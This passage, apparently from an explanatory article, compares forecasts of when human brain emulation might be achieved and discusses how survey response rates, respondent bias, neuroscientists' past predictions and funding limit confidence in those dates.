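| Sandberg, 2014 | Simulated scenarios | 50% by 2064, if ever |
| Metaculus, opened 2019 | 173 forecasters | November 2073 |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, surveyed in 2024 | Median neuroscientist | 50% by 2125 |
| Schons, 2026 | Trends and talks with experts | Late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later |

The forecasters predicted different things. Schons expects a generic human brain and makes the date conditional on earlier success with a small animal. The memory survey set a harder target, defining an emulation as a digital brain whose behaviour nobody could tell apart from the original's.

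### Who answers, and how forecasts turn out

In a May 2026 article presenting a report that one of its researchers helped to write, the Allen Institute wrote that scientists now consider human emulation "a matter of when, not if". Only 22% of neuroscientists expect uploading, which suggests that most would not go that far, although some may believe in emulation but reject the idea that a mind can be "transferred".

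Surveys are good for checking claims like this about what scientists believe, but they are weaker evidence about what will happen, and they depend on who replies. The memory survey's response rate was 12% among engram researchers, who received $75 for finishing, and 7% among the conference group, who received $20. One of its authors works for a foundation that promotes preserving people after death, and another has written a book arguing that society should abolish death. But the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so uploading enthusiasts had no special reason to reply.

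Navarro-Peña and colleagues sent their survey to more than 280,000 addresses, and only 1.4% of the people they reached responded. If those who expect uploading were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, the true share would be about 12% instead of 22%. If they were half as likely, it would be about 36%.

Expertise may not help much with such questions either. In the memory survey, engram researchers put the odds of decoding a preserved brain at 30% and the conference group put them at 50%, but the groups were small enough that the difference could be due to chance. Respondents' own estimates were also closely related to their guesses about what other neuroscientists would say. Some commented that their answers were "wild speculation".

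Neuroscientists' earlier predictions have a mixed record. *The Future of the Brain, past and present* (Mineault, 2026) revisits a 2014 collection of essays by leading researchers. The Allen Institute's planners had promised detailed maps of the brain's cell types and connections, and delivered them. Markram had promised a simulation of a human brain, which was never completed. In an afterword set in 2064, two contributors had imagined a public backlash against the project in the 2020s, but it began much sooner.

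Mineault concludes that a detailed plan generally succeeds when it has a budget and an organisation behind it, and that neuroscientists are very bad at predicting technologies that improve exponentially. Human emulation has had roadmaps since 2008, but no budget near the tens of billions of dollars that Schons thinks it would need. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation. Any of these dates could be too late if funding increases greatly, and all of them could be too early if emulation turns out to require details of the brain that nobody is measuring yet.
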